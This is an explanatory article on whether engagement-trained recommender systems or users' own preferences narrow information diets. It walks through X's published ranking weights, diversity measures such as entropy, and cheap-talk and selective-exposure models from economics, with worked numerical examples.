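# Do user preferences explain why engagement-trained AI narrows what people see?

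## What a narrow information diet is and who selects it

A recommender system is software that picks, from a very large stock, the few posts, videos or articles that a person sees on opening an app. Most large platforms train a model on recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and return visits (together, "engagement") and put the items with the highest predicted engagement at the top. An information diet is the mix of topics, sources and viewpoints that a person meets over a period. Critics have worried for a quarter of a century that personalised media narrow that diet, and the worry now extends to chatbots, which developers train partly on users' approval. Some economists suggest that users' own preferences could cause most of any narrowing that occurs.

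The terms "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" reflect a disagreement about what is to blame for narrow information diets. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised "echo chamber" in 2001, thinking of people who shut themselves in with opinions they agree with. The activist Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" in 2011 for what software creates around people, "a unique universe of information for each of us". In *The truth behind filter bubbles*, Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute at Oxford still distinguishes the two. He uses "echo chamber" for too much news that a person likes, whatever the cause, and "filter bubble" only when algorithmic filtering is the cause.

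Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, collected definitions of "filter bubble" and found that they hardly overlap. One requires recommendations to become less diverse over time, while another covers people who prefer to talk among themselves, even if no algorithm is involved. The measures differ as much, with some researchers counting visits to news sites of the opposite political slant and others averaging the slant of recommended videos. Two studies can reach opposite conclusions about filter bubbles because they measured entirely different things, so it is safer to begin by tracing the path of a single item to a user.

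### From the stock to the click

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code, so its main feed, "For You", is the one whose selection process is easiest to trace. Suppose a local reporter posts about a vote on the city budget. An hour later, a user who mostly reads about football and does not follow the reporter opens the app.

Someone first has to write the post, and X's moderation must not remove it. This user's tastes play no part in either.

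The next step is retrieval. Large platforms hold hundreds of millions of items, and no ranking model can evaluate them all at every request. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) explains that these systems therefore fetch a pool of candidates first and rank only those. The documentation that X (2026) released in May describes two main routes into the pool. A component called Thunder collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, which the user chose, though perhaps years ago. The other, Phoenix, looks for posts by strangers. One neural network turns the user's features and engagement history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for every post, and the system takes the posts whose numbers best match the user's. The budget post can only enter through Phoenix. If the user's history is all football, the match will probably be poor, and the post will drop out at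 this step without the user ever having turned it down.

A few thousand posts reach the pool, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the code that X released in August 2026. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted words. The user deliberately chooses the blocks and mutes, and X sets the other rules.

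The ranking model scores the remaining posts, the system keeps 50, and 35 reach the feed after a last round of safety checks. Those 35 are the user's exposure, which means what a platform puts in front of a person. Consumption is what the person then opens, watches or reads. The user chooses among actual items only at this stage, when roughly one candidate in a hundred is left. The system records the click, which becomes part of the history Phoenix uses to retrieve and rank posts at the next request.

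### How the ranking scores a post

X's model does not predict quality. It predicts how likely this particular user is to take each of a long list of actions, among them liking the post, replying, copying its link, following its author, pressing "not interested" and reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

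This is engagement-trained ranking in its usual form. X left the weights out of its May documentation but published them on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists them for the Russian trade site SecurityLab: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for following the author, 5 for a reply and 20 for a copied link. Unwelcome reactions carry large negative weights, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the chance that one viewer will do something, not a count of what other people have done, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day to explain this. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a huge weight it would hardly affect the score.

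The table applies four of these weights to the football fan. The probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Football clip: probability | Football clip: points | Budget post: probability | Budget post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.0500 | 6% | 0.0300 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.0100 | 0.6% | 0.0060 |
| Reply | 5 | 2% | 0.1000 | 1.2% | 0.0600 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.0432 | 0.1% | −0.0432 |
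| Sum | | | 0.1168 | | 0.0528 |

The user follows the account that posted the clip but not the one that posted the budget post. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow by 0.75, which lowers the budget post's score to about 0.040. That is a third of the clip's score, although the model predicts that this user will like, repost or reply to the budget post 60% as often as the clip. If the predicted chance that the user marks the budget post "not interested" rose from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, its score would fall to 0.007.

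The system then sorts posts by score, so if 35 football posts score above 0.04, football can fill the feed even though the model predicts a fair amount of interest in the budget. X limits this in two ways. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, with a floor at 25%, and a later step gives up some score to avoid showing similar posts. The author rule does little for the budget post, because the 35 football posts can come from 35 different accounts, but the variety step might get it into the feed.

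Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish two parts of the formula that ranks a feed. The probabilities of user actions, such as replies and likes, are forecast from what users have done, while the weights on those actions are the platform's judgement. X cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 in the 2023 code to 5 in August 2026. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one person's running commentary on the public code, by early December the weight of "not interested" had moved from −43.2 to −55.72 and that of a like from 0.5 to 0.708. It would be odd to explain those changes by any one user's tastes.

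Other platforms publish less, but the scheme is common. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) reproduces a simplified formula that gives 1 point for a like, 3 for a comment and 10 for a share, and deducts points for clickbait and low-quality news. According to Brown, no real platform ranks by engagement alone. Platforms also decide which behaviour counts. Around 2011–2012, YouTube changed its main target from clicks to watch time. Gamba and colleagues report two compatible explanations for the switch: misleading thumbnails were less effective at winning watch time than clicks, and watch time sold more advertising.

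Published code is limited evidence of how a feed works. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's 2025 code release backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 places where the running system depended on a model, list or setting that X had not released. X published many of the missing numbers in its August 2026 release, but outsiders still cannot confirm that the public code is the code that runs.

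### Self-selected and pre-selected personalisation

Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues (2016), in *Should we worry about filter bubbles?*, supply the terms for the two kinds of narrowing. Self-selected personalisation comes from a person's own deliberate choice of content or sources. Their example is an opponent of immigration who avoids reports on what a country has gained from it and pays close attention to stories about its problems. Sunstein's later phrase "information cocoons", for places where "we hear only what we choose", belongs here. In pre-selected personalisation a website, an advertiser or an algorithm does the narrowing for the user, often without the user's deliberate choice or knowledge. This is Pariser's bubble. (The review found little evidence in 2016 to justify worry about it.)

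The categories overlap, as noted in the review. Someone who uses Facebook because it curates the newsfeed has chosen pre-selected personalisation, while someone who believes the feed shows everything has not, even though the two may see identical posts. A recent and purer example of chosen personalisation is MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, DiResta and Kramer (2026) describe it as a feed whose users can inspect and change the ranking.

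A like is harder to classify. The user means to approve of one post, but the system uses the like as evidence about many later ones. By the 2016 definitions, the resulting feed is pre-selected because nobody deliberately asked for it, even though it is based on the user's free actions. The algorithm can therefore have selected a post that the user's preferences also explain. People arguing about filter bubbles often treat these as competing explanations, but identifying who selected a post doesn't establish whose preferences led to the selection.

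### Measuring narrowness

A common measure of diversity is entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. If a share *p* of a person's diet goes to each category, then

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

and the unit is the bit. A diet of 60% football and 40% politics has an entropy of 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32, or 0.97 bits, just under the maximum of 1 bit for two topics. At 98% football and 2% politics the sum is 0.98 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 5.64, about 0.14 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy turns it into something easier to picture, the number of equally common topics that would give the same diversity. The 60/40 diet is worth 1.96 topics and the 98/2 diet 1.10.

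The entropy score depends on the choice of categories. Splitting "football" into twenty clubs makes the same reading look much more varied. Entropy also ignores how different the categories are, so an even split between two socialist magazines scores the same 1 bit as an even split between a socialist and a conservative one. Nor does it show which category dominates, since 98% politics and 2% football also scores 0.14 bits. Stray and colleagues ask researchers to distinguish slant from diversity for a related reason, which is that a feed can lean heavily to one side and still contain a wide range, or be politically centrist and contain almost none.

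A study's results also depend on which kind of diversity it counts. Someone who reads ten outlets equally, but only their election coverage, all of it backing the same candidate, has a source diversity of 3.3 bits and a topic and viewpoint diversity of zero. Someone who reads only one good general newspaper has a source diversity of zero but may well encounter more topics and opinions than most people. X's rule against repeated authors affects source diversity, while worries about democracy mostly concern viewpoint diversity. A ranking change that improves one kind of diversity can leave the others unchanged.

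### Narrower than what?

The claim that ranking narrows what people see is incomplete unless it specifies what the ranked feed is being compared with. Suppose again that there are two topics, and that a ranked feed gives our football fan 80% football and 20% politics (0.72 bits). A random draw from everything on the platform would have given 50/50 (1 bit). A chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in order of time, would have given 70/30 (0.88 bits). Choosing alone at a newsstand, the same person would have picked 90/10 (0.47 bits). The ranked feed is then narrower than random exposure, somewhat narrower than the chronological feed, and much broader than what the person would have chosen unaided.

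Random exposure is the weakest of the comparisons because it counts all filtering, including the user's own, and nobody has ever read the news at random. Fletcher argues, against much of the filter-bubble literature, that people have always personalised their news by buying one paper and ignoring another, so an algorithm should be compared with the realistic alternative. In Fletcher's British data, readers stuck to a couple of favourite outlets offline and used a wider range online.

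The chronological feed is a useful baseline because it already exists and researchers can assign people to it at random. European law also gives such feeds some support, because the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling. But the chronological feed is not neutral, because it over-represents whoever posts most often and depends on which accounts the user follows. X's recommender inserts suggestions of whom to follow into the ranked feed, so the algorithm may already have shaped some of what users see in the "unranked" one.

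Testing whether preferences explain narrowing requires comparing what people see with what they would choose without the ranking. The ranking reproduces a person's preference if the two mixes match, and amplifies it if what they see is narrower. Unaided choice is hard to observe on a platform, because people choose from what the ranking has already shown them. Experiments have to approximate it, and the better the approximation, the more researchers can learn about users' preferences from the results.

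### Two selection biases and four explanations

The term "selection bias" can cause confusion because it has two meanings. In discussions of the media, it often means that people pick what suits them, which communication researchers call selective exposure. Statisticians use it to mean an error that arises because the data are not a random sample. Ranking models are prone to this second kind because they learn from clicks, and users can click only on posts that an earlier ranking showed them. A user who never saw a budget post has no record of liking one, so the model can treat someone with broad interests as having narrow ones.

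There are four competing explanations for narrow information diets, and two of them attribute the narrowing to users' preferences. The first, which goes back to a 1982 model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, holds that people have good reason to prefer sources that share their aims because they learn more from them. Other economists argue that people choose sources that fit their existing beliefs, whether or not they learn more from them. Critics of the platforms instead blame the goal of maximising engagement, arguing that a system with this goal will show less variety than its users would choose whenever variety reduces clicks. The fourth explanation is a feedback loop in which users' choices train the ranking and the ranking limits their next choices, so that a mild preference can grow into a narrow diet that neither the users nor the platform intended.

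## The Crawford–Sobel view that people learn more from sources that share their aims

The first of the four explanations rests on trust, since people can believe more of what a source tells them when the source wants what they want. The reasoning comes from a model that doesn't involve media. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied how much an informed party will reveal to an uninformed one when their aims partly differ and the messages themselves neither help nor harm either party. Theorists already knew that the informed party can reveal everything if the two share identical aims, and that its messages are worthless if their aims are directly opposed. Crawford and Sobel worked out the cases in between.

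### Why a free message cannot be exact

Suppose a city council asks residents how large a tax rise they would support, from nothing to $1,000 a year per household. Put that range on a scale from 0 to 1. A newspaper columnist has been through the city's accounts and a reader has not. Events then run in this order:

1. The columnist, who is the sender, learns the state, θ. This is the tax rise that would suit the reader best if the reader knew everything. The reader, who is the receiver, knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
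2. The columnist publishes a message. It is cheap talk, which means that it costs nothing, binds no one and is impossible for the reader to verify.
3. The reader takes an action, *a*, which here is the tax rise to support.

The columnist cares more about public services than the reader does, so she wants a rise that is higher by a fixed amount, *b*. This is the preference gap, which economists call "bias". Both of them know its size. Their losses are

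Receiver's loss = (*a* − θ)²

Sender's loss = (*a* − θ − *b*)²

and because of the squares, an error twice as large hurts four times as much.

If the reader believed every figure in the column, the columnist would overstate the true one. With θ at 0.40 and *b* at 0.05, she would write 0.45 and get exactly the action she wants. A reader who understood this would subtract 0.05, the columnist would respond by writing 0.50, and the figures would soon be meaningless. In an equilibrium, neither the columnist nor the reader can gain by changing only their own way of writing or reading. When the state can take any value on the scale, exact honesty is never an equilibrium, however small the gap between their aims.

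A sender whose aims differ from the receiver's may still tell the truth if the possible states are far enough apart. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate game theory course at MIT, gives an example with four possible states (0, ¼, ½ and ¾) and a gap of 3/16 between the sender's and receiver's ideal actions. A trusted sender who sees state 0 gains by claiming ¼, because the action then lands 1/16 from her ideal instead of 3/16. If the gap were below ⅛, half the distance between neighboring states, she would tell the truth, because the same lie would overshoot her ideal by more than the truth undershoots it.

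### From exact figures to intervals

Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender divides the scale into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the state. The columnist writes "a small rise", "a moderate rise" or "a large rise", and those words are too coarse for slight exaggeration. The reader learns only the interval, so the best choice is its midpoint.

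The position of the cutoffs follows from one condition. When the state lies exactly on a cutoff, the columnist must be indifferent between the message for the interval below and the message for the interval above. If she strictly preferred the upper one, she would also prefer it slightly below the cutoff, and the cutoff would not be where she switches. Call three successive cutoffs *t*ₙ₋₁, *t*ₙ and *t*ₙ₊₁. At *t*ₙ her ideal action is *t*ₙ + *b*, and she is indifferent when that lies halfway between the two midpoints:

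*t*ₙ + *b* = ½ × [(*t*ₙ₋₁ + *t*ₙ)/2 + (*t*ₙ + *t*ₙ₊₁)/2]

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives the cutoff rule:

*t*ₙ₊₁ = 2*t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋₁ + 4*b*

Each interval is therefore longer than the one before it by 4*b*. Messages about larger rises are vaguer because the columnist is always tempted to exaggerate, so a claim that the city needs a large rise deserves less trust than an admission that it needs a small one.

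The intervals must also fit on the scale, so the lengths of *N* intervals must add up to 1. This requires the first to have length 1/*N* − 2*b*(*N* − 1), which must be positive. So *N* intervals are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1, and a wider gap *b* allows fewer intervals.

Equilibria with any smaller number of intervals also exist, down to a single interval. In that "babbling" equilibrium, the columnist writes at random, the reader ignores her, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Crawford and Sobel concentrated on the equilibrium with the most intervals, which under their further assumptions both parties prefer before the sender learns the state. Their original proof that the interval equilibria exist contained mistakes. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, gave a counterexample to the faulty steps and a correct proof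 of the theorem. The arithmetic in the tax example does not depend on this correction, because its cutoffs can be computed directly.

### Gaps of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.25

If a columnist wants $50 more than the reader does, *b* is 0.05. Four intervals are impossible because 2 × 0.05 × 4 × 3 = 1.2, which is not less than 1. Three are possible because the same calculation gives 0.6. The first interval has length ⅓ − 0.2 = 0.133, and each later interval is 0.2 longer than the one before, so the cutoffs are 0.133 and 0.467. The indifference condition holds at the first cutoff because the columnist's ideal there is 0.183, which is 0.117 away from each of the reader's two possible actions, 0.067 and 0.300.

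The state falls in an interval of length *L* with probability *L*, and the variance within the interval is *L*²/12, so the interval adds *L*³/12 to the reader's expected loss. The total is (0.133³ + 0.333³ + 0.533³)/12, or 0.016. The same steps give the other rows of the table. The last column compares each loss with 0.083, the expected loss of a reader with no information.

| Preference gap *b* | Intervals | Cutoffs | Reader's possible actions | Reader's expected loss | Uncertainty removed |
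|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.067, 0.300, 0.733 | 0.016 | 81% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.05, 0.55 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0% |

If the gap is $200, the columnist can credibly say only whether the right figure is above or below $100, even though she knows it to the dollar. If the gap is $250, she can't credibly say anything about it. Neither gap makes her a fanatic, and in both cases she and the reader would agree on which way to move the figure if they learned that the city's finances were worse than expected.

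The columnist suffers from this too. Her expected loss is the reader's plus *b*², or about 0.018 when the gap is 0.05. If she could commit to printing the exact figure, her loss would be only 0.0025. She would therefore prefer to give up the ability to exaggerate, but under cheap talk readers have no reason to believe she has done so.

### Letting the reader choose the columnist

In the 1982 model, one sender and one receiver cannot leave each other, whereas a media user can leave. Suppose three equally well-informed columnists write about the budget, their aims differ from the reader's by 0.05, 0.20 and 0.30, and the reader has time for one. The reader should pick the columnist with the closest aims, because the expected loss would be about a quarter of what it would be with the second columnist, and the third would convey no information. A person who did this on every subject would read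 a narrow range of sources and be better informed as a result.

This reader has no preference for agreement and no earlier opinion to protect. The columnist whose aims are closest to the reader's may recommend a rise of $67 or of $733, and the reader will act on either. A source is like-minded here if it shares the reader's aims, even if it doesn't share their beliefs. How closely their aims match also depends on the subject. A conservative who trusts a socialist film critic with the same taste in films fits the model, so the argument doesn't by itself predict that people will choose sources with the same political leaning on every subject.

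The view also assumes that the columnists know the same amount. A close friend who has never seen the accounts leaves the reader with a loss of 0.083, while an expert whose aims differ from the reader's by 0.20 leaves a smaller loss.

A harder requirement is that readers know how far each source's aims are from their own. On a platform full of strangers, they will often have to guess, and the obvious clue is whether the source tends to agree with them. An observer then can't tell choosing by shared aims from choosing by shared beliefs. *Optimal Echo Chambers* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any difference in aims. In its model, every source is unbiased but some are better than others, and the reader can't tell which. Reports close to what the reader already expected are more likely to come from good sources, so the reader can benefit from sampling only those. Reading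 a narrow range of sources can therefore be a sensible response to unreliable sources as well as to biased ones, and it will be hard to separate these explanations using data on who reads what.

Giovanniello (2025), in *Echo Chambers*, modelled voters who pass on what they have learned from campaign advertising. Echo chambers arose from the voters' strategic communication, but ideological closeness between two voters was not enough to create one, because the direction of each voter's bias also mattered.

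### Sorting in a crowd

Social media users are senders as well as receivers, and a user's choice of whom to talk with affects what others are willing to say. *Why Echo Chambers are Useful* (Jann and Schottmüller, 2018) models this case. Each of *n* people has a best action that depends on the sum of *n* separate facts, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Everyone receives a private hint about one fact, and the hint is right with probability *p*. Each person then enters one of several "rooms", sends a free message to everybody in it, and acts. People care about their own action and, with weight α, about the actions of others.

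People report their hints truthfully if their own aims lie within *p* − ½ of the average aims of everyone else in the room. If their aims are further away, they would distort their messages to steer the others. The others know this, so the messages carry no information.

In a group of ten residents whose hints are right 80% of the time, the limit is 0.30. Suppose five of them want a tax rise that is *b* higher than the other five want. If *b* is 0.50 and all ten share a room, each person's aims are 5/9 × 0.50 = 0.28 away from the average of the other nine. That is within the limit, so everybody is honest and ends up with ten hints. If *b* is 0.65, the distance rises to 0.36, the residents stop being honest, and each has only their own hint. Splitting into two rooms by aims then gives everyone five hints. Jann and Schottmüller call echo chambers useful in this sense, because the split is a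 Pareto improvement, which leaves nobody worse off. It is still second best, since all ten residents would know more if their aims were close enough for them to be honest in one room.

The split may not last, because a resident can learn more by visiting the other group's room. The visitor will not be believed there but can listen. The five hosts go on talking honestly among themselves, so the visitor leaves with six hints instead of the five available at home, while the four people left behind have only four each. With these numbers, a resident stays home only if α, the concern for how others act, is at least ¼. Jann and Schottmüller later described it as a major problem that people may segregate too little. The hosts can tolerate three such visitors. A fourth would give them enough reason to try to influence their listeners instead of informing them, and no one in the room would learn anything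 from what the others said.

So in this model, people whose aims are far apart can't speak honestly to each other, but one side can still learn by overhearing the other. Most posts on a public platform can be overheard. A feed that showed users what distant groups tell their own members could teach them a good deal, at least until those groups began to write with outsiders in mind.

The case for sorting also depends on how a society is divided. If eight residents are on one side and two on the other, with the same gap of 0.65, the majority stays honest in a shared room. The two outsiders then get nine hints, compared with two under complete separation, and the majority would gain nothing from separating. A single room can also be best when most people's aims are bunched in the middle, and moderates can make honesty possible between people who would otherwise mislead each other. Sorting helps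 everyone mainly when the groups are similar in size and their aims are far apart. According to Jann and Schottmüller, sorting is needed more when people are uncertain about each other's aims.

A columnist with a mixed readership benefits from something similar. If she wants more tax than half her readers and less than the other half, overstating the figure would move one half closer to her view and the other half further from it. Wolitzky notes that she may then be able to tell the truth in public, even though neither half could trust her in private. She would lose that credibility if she wrote a separate column for each half.

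This argument assumes that people count each hint once. In the model, the hints are independent and everyone knows it. In a real group of friends, five people may repost the same article, and a reader who treats the reposts as five independent sources will become too confident. In a survey of work on echo chambers, the economists Levy and Razin use the word "echo" only for this failure to allow for repeated and correlated information. People in like-minded groups may get more honest messages and still end up with worse beliefs. The cheap-talk argument doesn't settle whether this happens, because it depends on how well people keep track of where information came from.

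### What the Twitter data show

Jann and Schottmüller also looked for their mechanism in real conversations. Some of this work began in the echo-chamber paper and now appears in *Political Debate on Social Media* (Jann and Schottmüller, 2024). They collected 139,075 replies from 2,401 American Twitter users to 28,796 others, using a sample drawn in February 2021. They scored each user from 0 (left) to 1 (right) by comparing the words in the user's posts with the vocabulary of Democratic and Republican members of Congress. The same method sorted well-known journalists and commentators into the correct camp more than 85% of the time.

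Users were only slightly more likely to reply to people on their own side. Someone whose score was 0.10 further to the right replied to people whose scores were on average 0.014 further to the right, and a user's score accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the scores of the people they replied to. This is weak evidence of strong sorting, though replies are a poor guide to everything people see because people also reply to argue. Jann and Schottmüller treat the pattern as the users' choice, since users decide whom to follow, but Twitter's ranking also affected which posts users saw and could answer, and the data don't separate the two.

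The 2024 theory has one sender, one receiver and a state that is either 0 or 1. Messages that take no effort can inform the receiver as long as the gap *b* between the two people's aims is at most ½. Beyond that, a sender can still convince the receiver by making a visible effort, provided the effort lowers the sender's payoff by between 2*b* − 1 and 2*b* + 1. Below that range, liars would make the effort too, and above it, nobody would. In the data, replies to more distant users were longer, used longer words, contained more links and pictures, and were ruder. The theory fits that pattern, but the differences are small. An extra 0.10 of distance went with about two more characters in a reply that averaged 153, and annoyance could easily account for that. Jann and Schottmüller say they have not identified the cause.

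The study did not measure what receivers learned, which is the larger gap in this evidence. It shows that people behave somewhat as the theory predicts.

### Two columnists who can be compared

Newspapers have competitors, and a reader can compare reports from both sides. Reading widely could therefore be more informative than reading only like-minded sources, even if every source whose aims differ from the reader's is untrustworthy by itself.

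How much a second columnist with the opposite bias helps depends on how the reader handles disagreement. Suppose two columnists each have a gap of 0.20, one wanting more tax than the reader and the other less. In one equilibrium, the first can credibly say only whether the state is below 0.067, and the second only whether it is above 0.933. The reader's expected loss is then 0.054, slightly lower than the 0.061 from either columnist alone but much higher than the 0.016 from one columnist with a gap of 0.05.

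In theory, there is a far better equilibrium, in which both columnists print the exact figure because the reader punishes any disagreement. If the high-tax columnist reports 0.6 and the low-tax columnist 0.5, a reader who splits the difference rewards whichever of them exaggerated. To remove both columnists' incentive to lie, the reader would have to settle on a figure of at least 0.9 or at most 0.2. It is hard to imagine anyone reading the news this way. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, citing the economist Marco Battaglini's result that no robust equilibrium of this kind reveals everything if the biases are large enough and there is a small chance that a sender is mistaken.

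Battaglini gets a more hopeful result by dropping the single scale. A budget involves at least two questions, such as how much tax to raise and how much of it to spend on the police. Suppose one columnist is biased about tax but not policing, and the other is biased about policing but not tax. The reader can believe each columnist on the question where that columnist is unbiased. As long as their biases point in different directions, the two columnists together reveal everything, however extreme those biases are.

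Even a single self-interested sender can be informative when it has two things to compare. In an example by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, a seller offers two goods and wants to sell one, no matter which. The buyer can't trust praise of either good on its own, but the seller gains nothing by lying about which is better, and a truthful comparison raises the chance of a sale from ½ to ⅔. By the same reasoning, a party newspaper that always endorses its party may be a reasonably good guide to which of the party's candidates is more able.

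These results seriously undermine the simple conclusion that a distant source teaches nothing, because few political subjects have only one dimension. But the seller is honest only because he gains equally from every message, and a slight private preference for one of the goods could make him dishonest. Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi found that the full honesty in Battaglini's model can also fail when the possible states have limits, as any city budget does. Wolitzky expects several senders to reveal part of the truth in practice, but notes that theorists have done little work on how much, so the model does not yet show whether a reader learns more from two opponents than from one friend.

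Conversation may also help, though the gain in the best-known case is small. In Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's model, the two parties talk, draw lots, and talk again. When the gap between their aims is 0.10, this lowers the reader's expected loss from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

### Facts that a reader can check

Everything so far concerns messages that the reader can't verify. Now suppose that the columnist can print the city's accounts or leave them out, but can't forge them, and that the reader knows she has them. If the accounts show a large deficit, she will print them, because she wants a large tax rise. A reader who sees no accounts will therefore infer that the deficit is below average. The columnist will then also print accounts that show a deficit just below average, because otherwise the reader would infer a smaller one. The same reasoning applies to each smaller deficit, until leaving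 out the accounts can only mean that there is no deficit. The reader therefore learns the truth however much the columnist's preferences differ from the reader's.

Jann and Schottmüller doubt that this describes political argument online. People rarely have time to prove their case in a reply, and large questions such as the effects of immigration can seldom be settled by one document that an opponent would accept. If proof were readily available, they add, users would send each other a great deal of high-quality information even when they differ widely, and their data do not suggest this. Only about 3% of the replies contained a link. Easier access to sources might help less than one would hope, since a link persuades partly because someone took the trouble to find it. Jann and Schottmüller mention AI that supplies or checks evidence as a case where the indirect effect could work against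 the direct one.

The Crawford–Sobel view is probably right about arguments over immigration. But much of the news reports things like vote counts, court rulings, prices and match results, for which readers have little reason to insist on a source that shares their aims. The view is strongest when readers want a source's judgement on whether a policy will work, which expert to trust or how worried to be.

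### Reading without deciding anything

In the Crawford–Sobel model, information has value only because it improves a decision, but much of what people look at online leads to no decision. The football fan in the earlier example watches clips for fun, so it makes little sense to compare the fan's aims with those of a clip's author. If the fan's feed fills up with football, the cause is a taste for football, which is still a preference but has nothing to do with learning.

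Politics is less clear-cut because one vote almost never decides an election, so most readers would lose little by being wrong about the city's deficit. Jann and Schottmüller therefore treat the reader's resulting opinion as the action. That is reasonable for the sender, since many people care strongly about changing other people's minds. But the reader still needs a reason to want an accurate opinion, such as curiosity, pride or a sense of duty. The model doesn't cover readers who instead want an opinion that is comfortable or that their friends will like.

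The view therefore applies most naturally to health advice, product reviews, investment tips, and those parts of politics where people want to get things right. The model also leaves out the ranking system between the source and the reader, which may be trained toward other goals.

### What follows if the view is right

On this view, people should follow sources that share their aims even when those sources bring unwelcome news, and should change their minds more in response to them than to anyone else. Someone who wants good public services, for example, should be persuaded when a columnist who wants the same thing reports that a favourite programme has failed. This response to unwelcome news is the sharpest difference between learning from like-minded sources and merely enjoying their agreement. Clicks alone will not reveal it, because both motives lead people to the same columnist.

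If users prefer like-minded sources because they learn more from them, sorting should be strongest where aims are polarised and claims are hard to check, and weaker for plain facts. A person's preferred sources should also vary with the subject. A ranking that supplies like-minded sources would reproduce a preference users already have, so people given a chronological feed or a newsstand should pick a similar mix for themselves.

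Forcing distant sources on people should teach them little. If an experimenter adds posts from the other side to someone's feed, that person has good reason to discount them, and to ignore them at a gap of 0.25 or more. A source that speaks against its own interest should be an exception. The columnist with a gap of 0.20 is highly informative when she admits that the right rise is under $100, but that happens only one time in ten. Posts that contain proof, or that distant groups wrote for their own members, should also teach people more than posts written to persuade outsiders. Adding distant sources should do little harm, since a reader who knows the gap can disregard them. They do harm when they replace better sources; for example, switching from a columnist at a gap of 0.05 to one at 0.20 nearly quadruples the reader's expected loss.

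## The view that people select sources that fit their beliefs

In Crawford and Sobel's model, readers avoid columnists whose aims differ from their own because those columnists have a reason to mislead them. But people might favour like-minded sources even if every columnist were honest and shared their goals for the city. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) sort the explanations into three groups in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*. A source that leans the reader's way can be more useful for making a decision, more pleasant to read, or more credible. All three motives lead to the same purchase, but readers knowingly give up accuracy for comfort only when they choose a source because it is more pleasant to read.

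### The value of a biased adviser

Suppose a voter faces a local referendum with two options, L and R, one of which is better for the city. He thinks there is a 70% chance that L is better. Without advice, he votes L and is right with probability 0.70.

A left-leaning columnist has studied the evidence and recommends R only when the case for it is overwhelming. When L is better, the case for R is never overwhelming, so she always recommends L. When R is better, the case is overwhelming half the time. The voter knows her policy and follows her advice. He is now right whenever L is better (a 0.70 chance) and half the time when R is better (another 0.15), so his chance of deciding correctly rises to 0.85.

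The table compares her with a right-leaning columnist who has the mirror-image policy, and with a balanced columnist who is right 75% of the time whichever option is better.

| Columnist | Recommends L when L is better | Recommends R when R is better | Voter's chance of deciding correctly | His confidence in L after reading "L" | His confidence in L after reading "R" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 100% | 50% | 0.85 | 82% | 0% |
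| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 0.75 | 88% | 44% |
| Right-leaning | 50% | 100% | 0.70 | 100% | 54% |

When the right-leaning columnist recommends R, the voter's confidence in L falls to 54%, so he still votes L. When she recommends L, he becomes certain, but he was going to vote L anyway. Her column is no use to him because it never changes his vote, even though she is as honest and well informed as her left-leaning colleague.

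A voter can choose this way without any taste for agreement. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert derived selective exposure from the assumption that a decision maker with imperfect advice maximises utility. Biased advice is useful because it occasionally surprises the decision maker, even if it is no cheaper than neutral advice and has no value in itself. In *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998), Myers applied the argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a plan's harmful consequences in a way a neutral adviser can't.

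A voter with time for two columnists may still choose both from his own side. If their mistakes are independent, adding a second left-leaning columnist raises his chance of deciding correctly from 0.85 to 0.925. Adding a right-leaning columnist instead leaves it at 0.85, because when each recommends her own side, the recommendations cancel out and he returns to his original 70% confidence in L. Two right-leaning columnists would raise his chance from 0.70 to 0.825, since two recommendations of R are enough to change his vote. Several distant sources can therefore be useful even when one alone is not.

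How strongly the voter prefers one side's columnist also depends on how sure he already is. If he is 60% confident in L, the left-leaning columnist raises his chance of deciding correctly to 0.80 and the right-leaning one raises it to 0.70. At 50%, the two are equally useful. The right-leaning columnist becomes worthless to him only when his confidence in L reaches two-thirds, so this theory predicts that the most certain people will read the narrowest range of sources.

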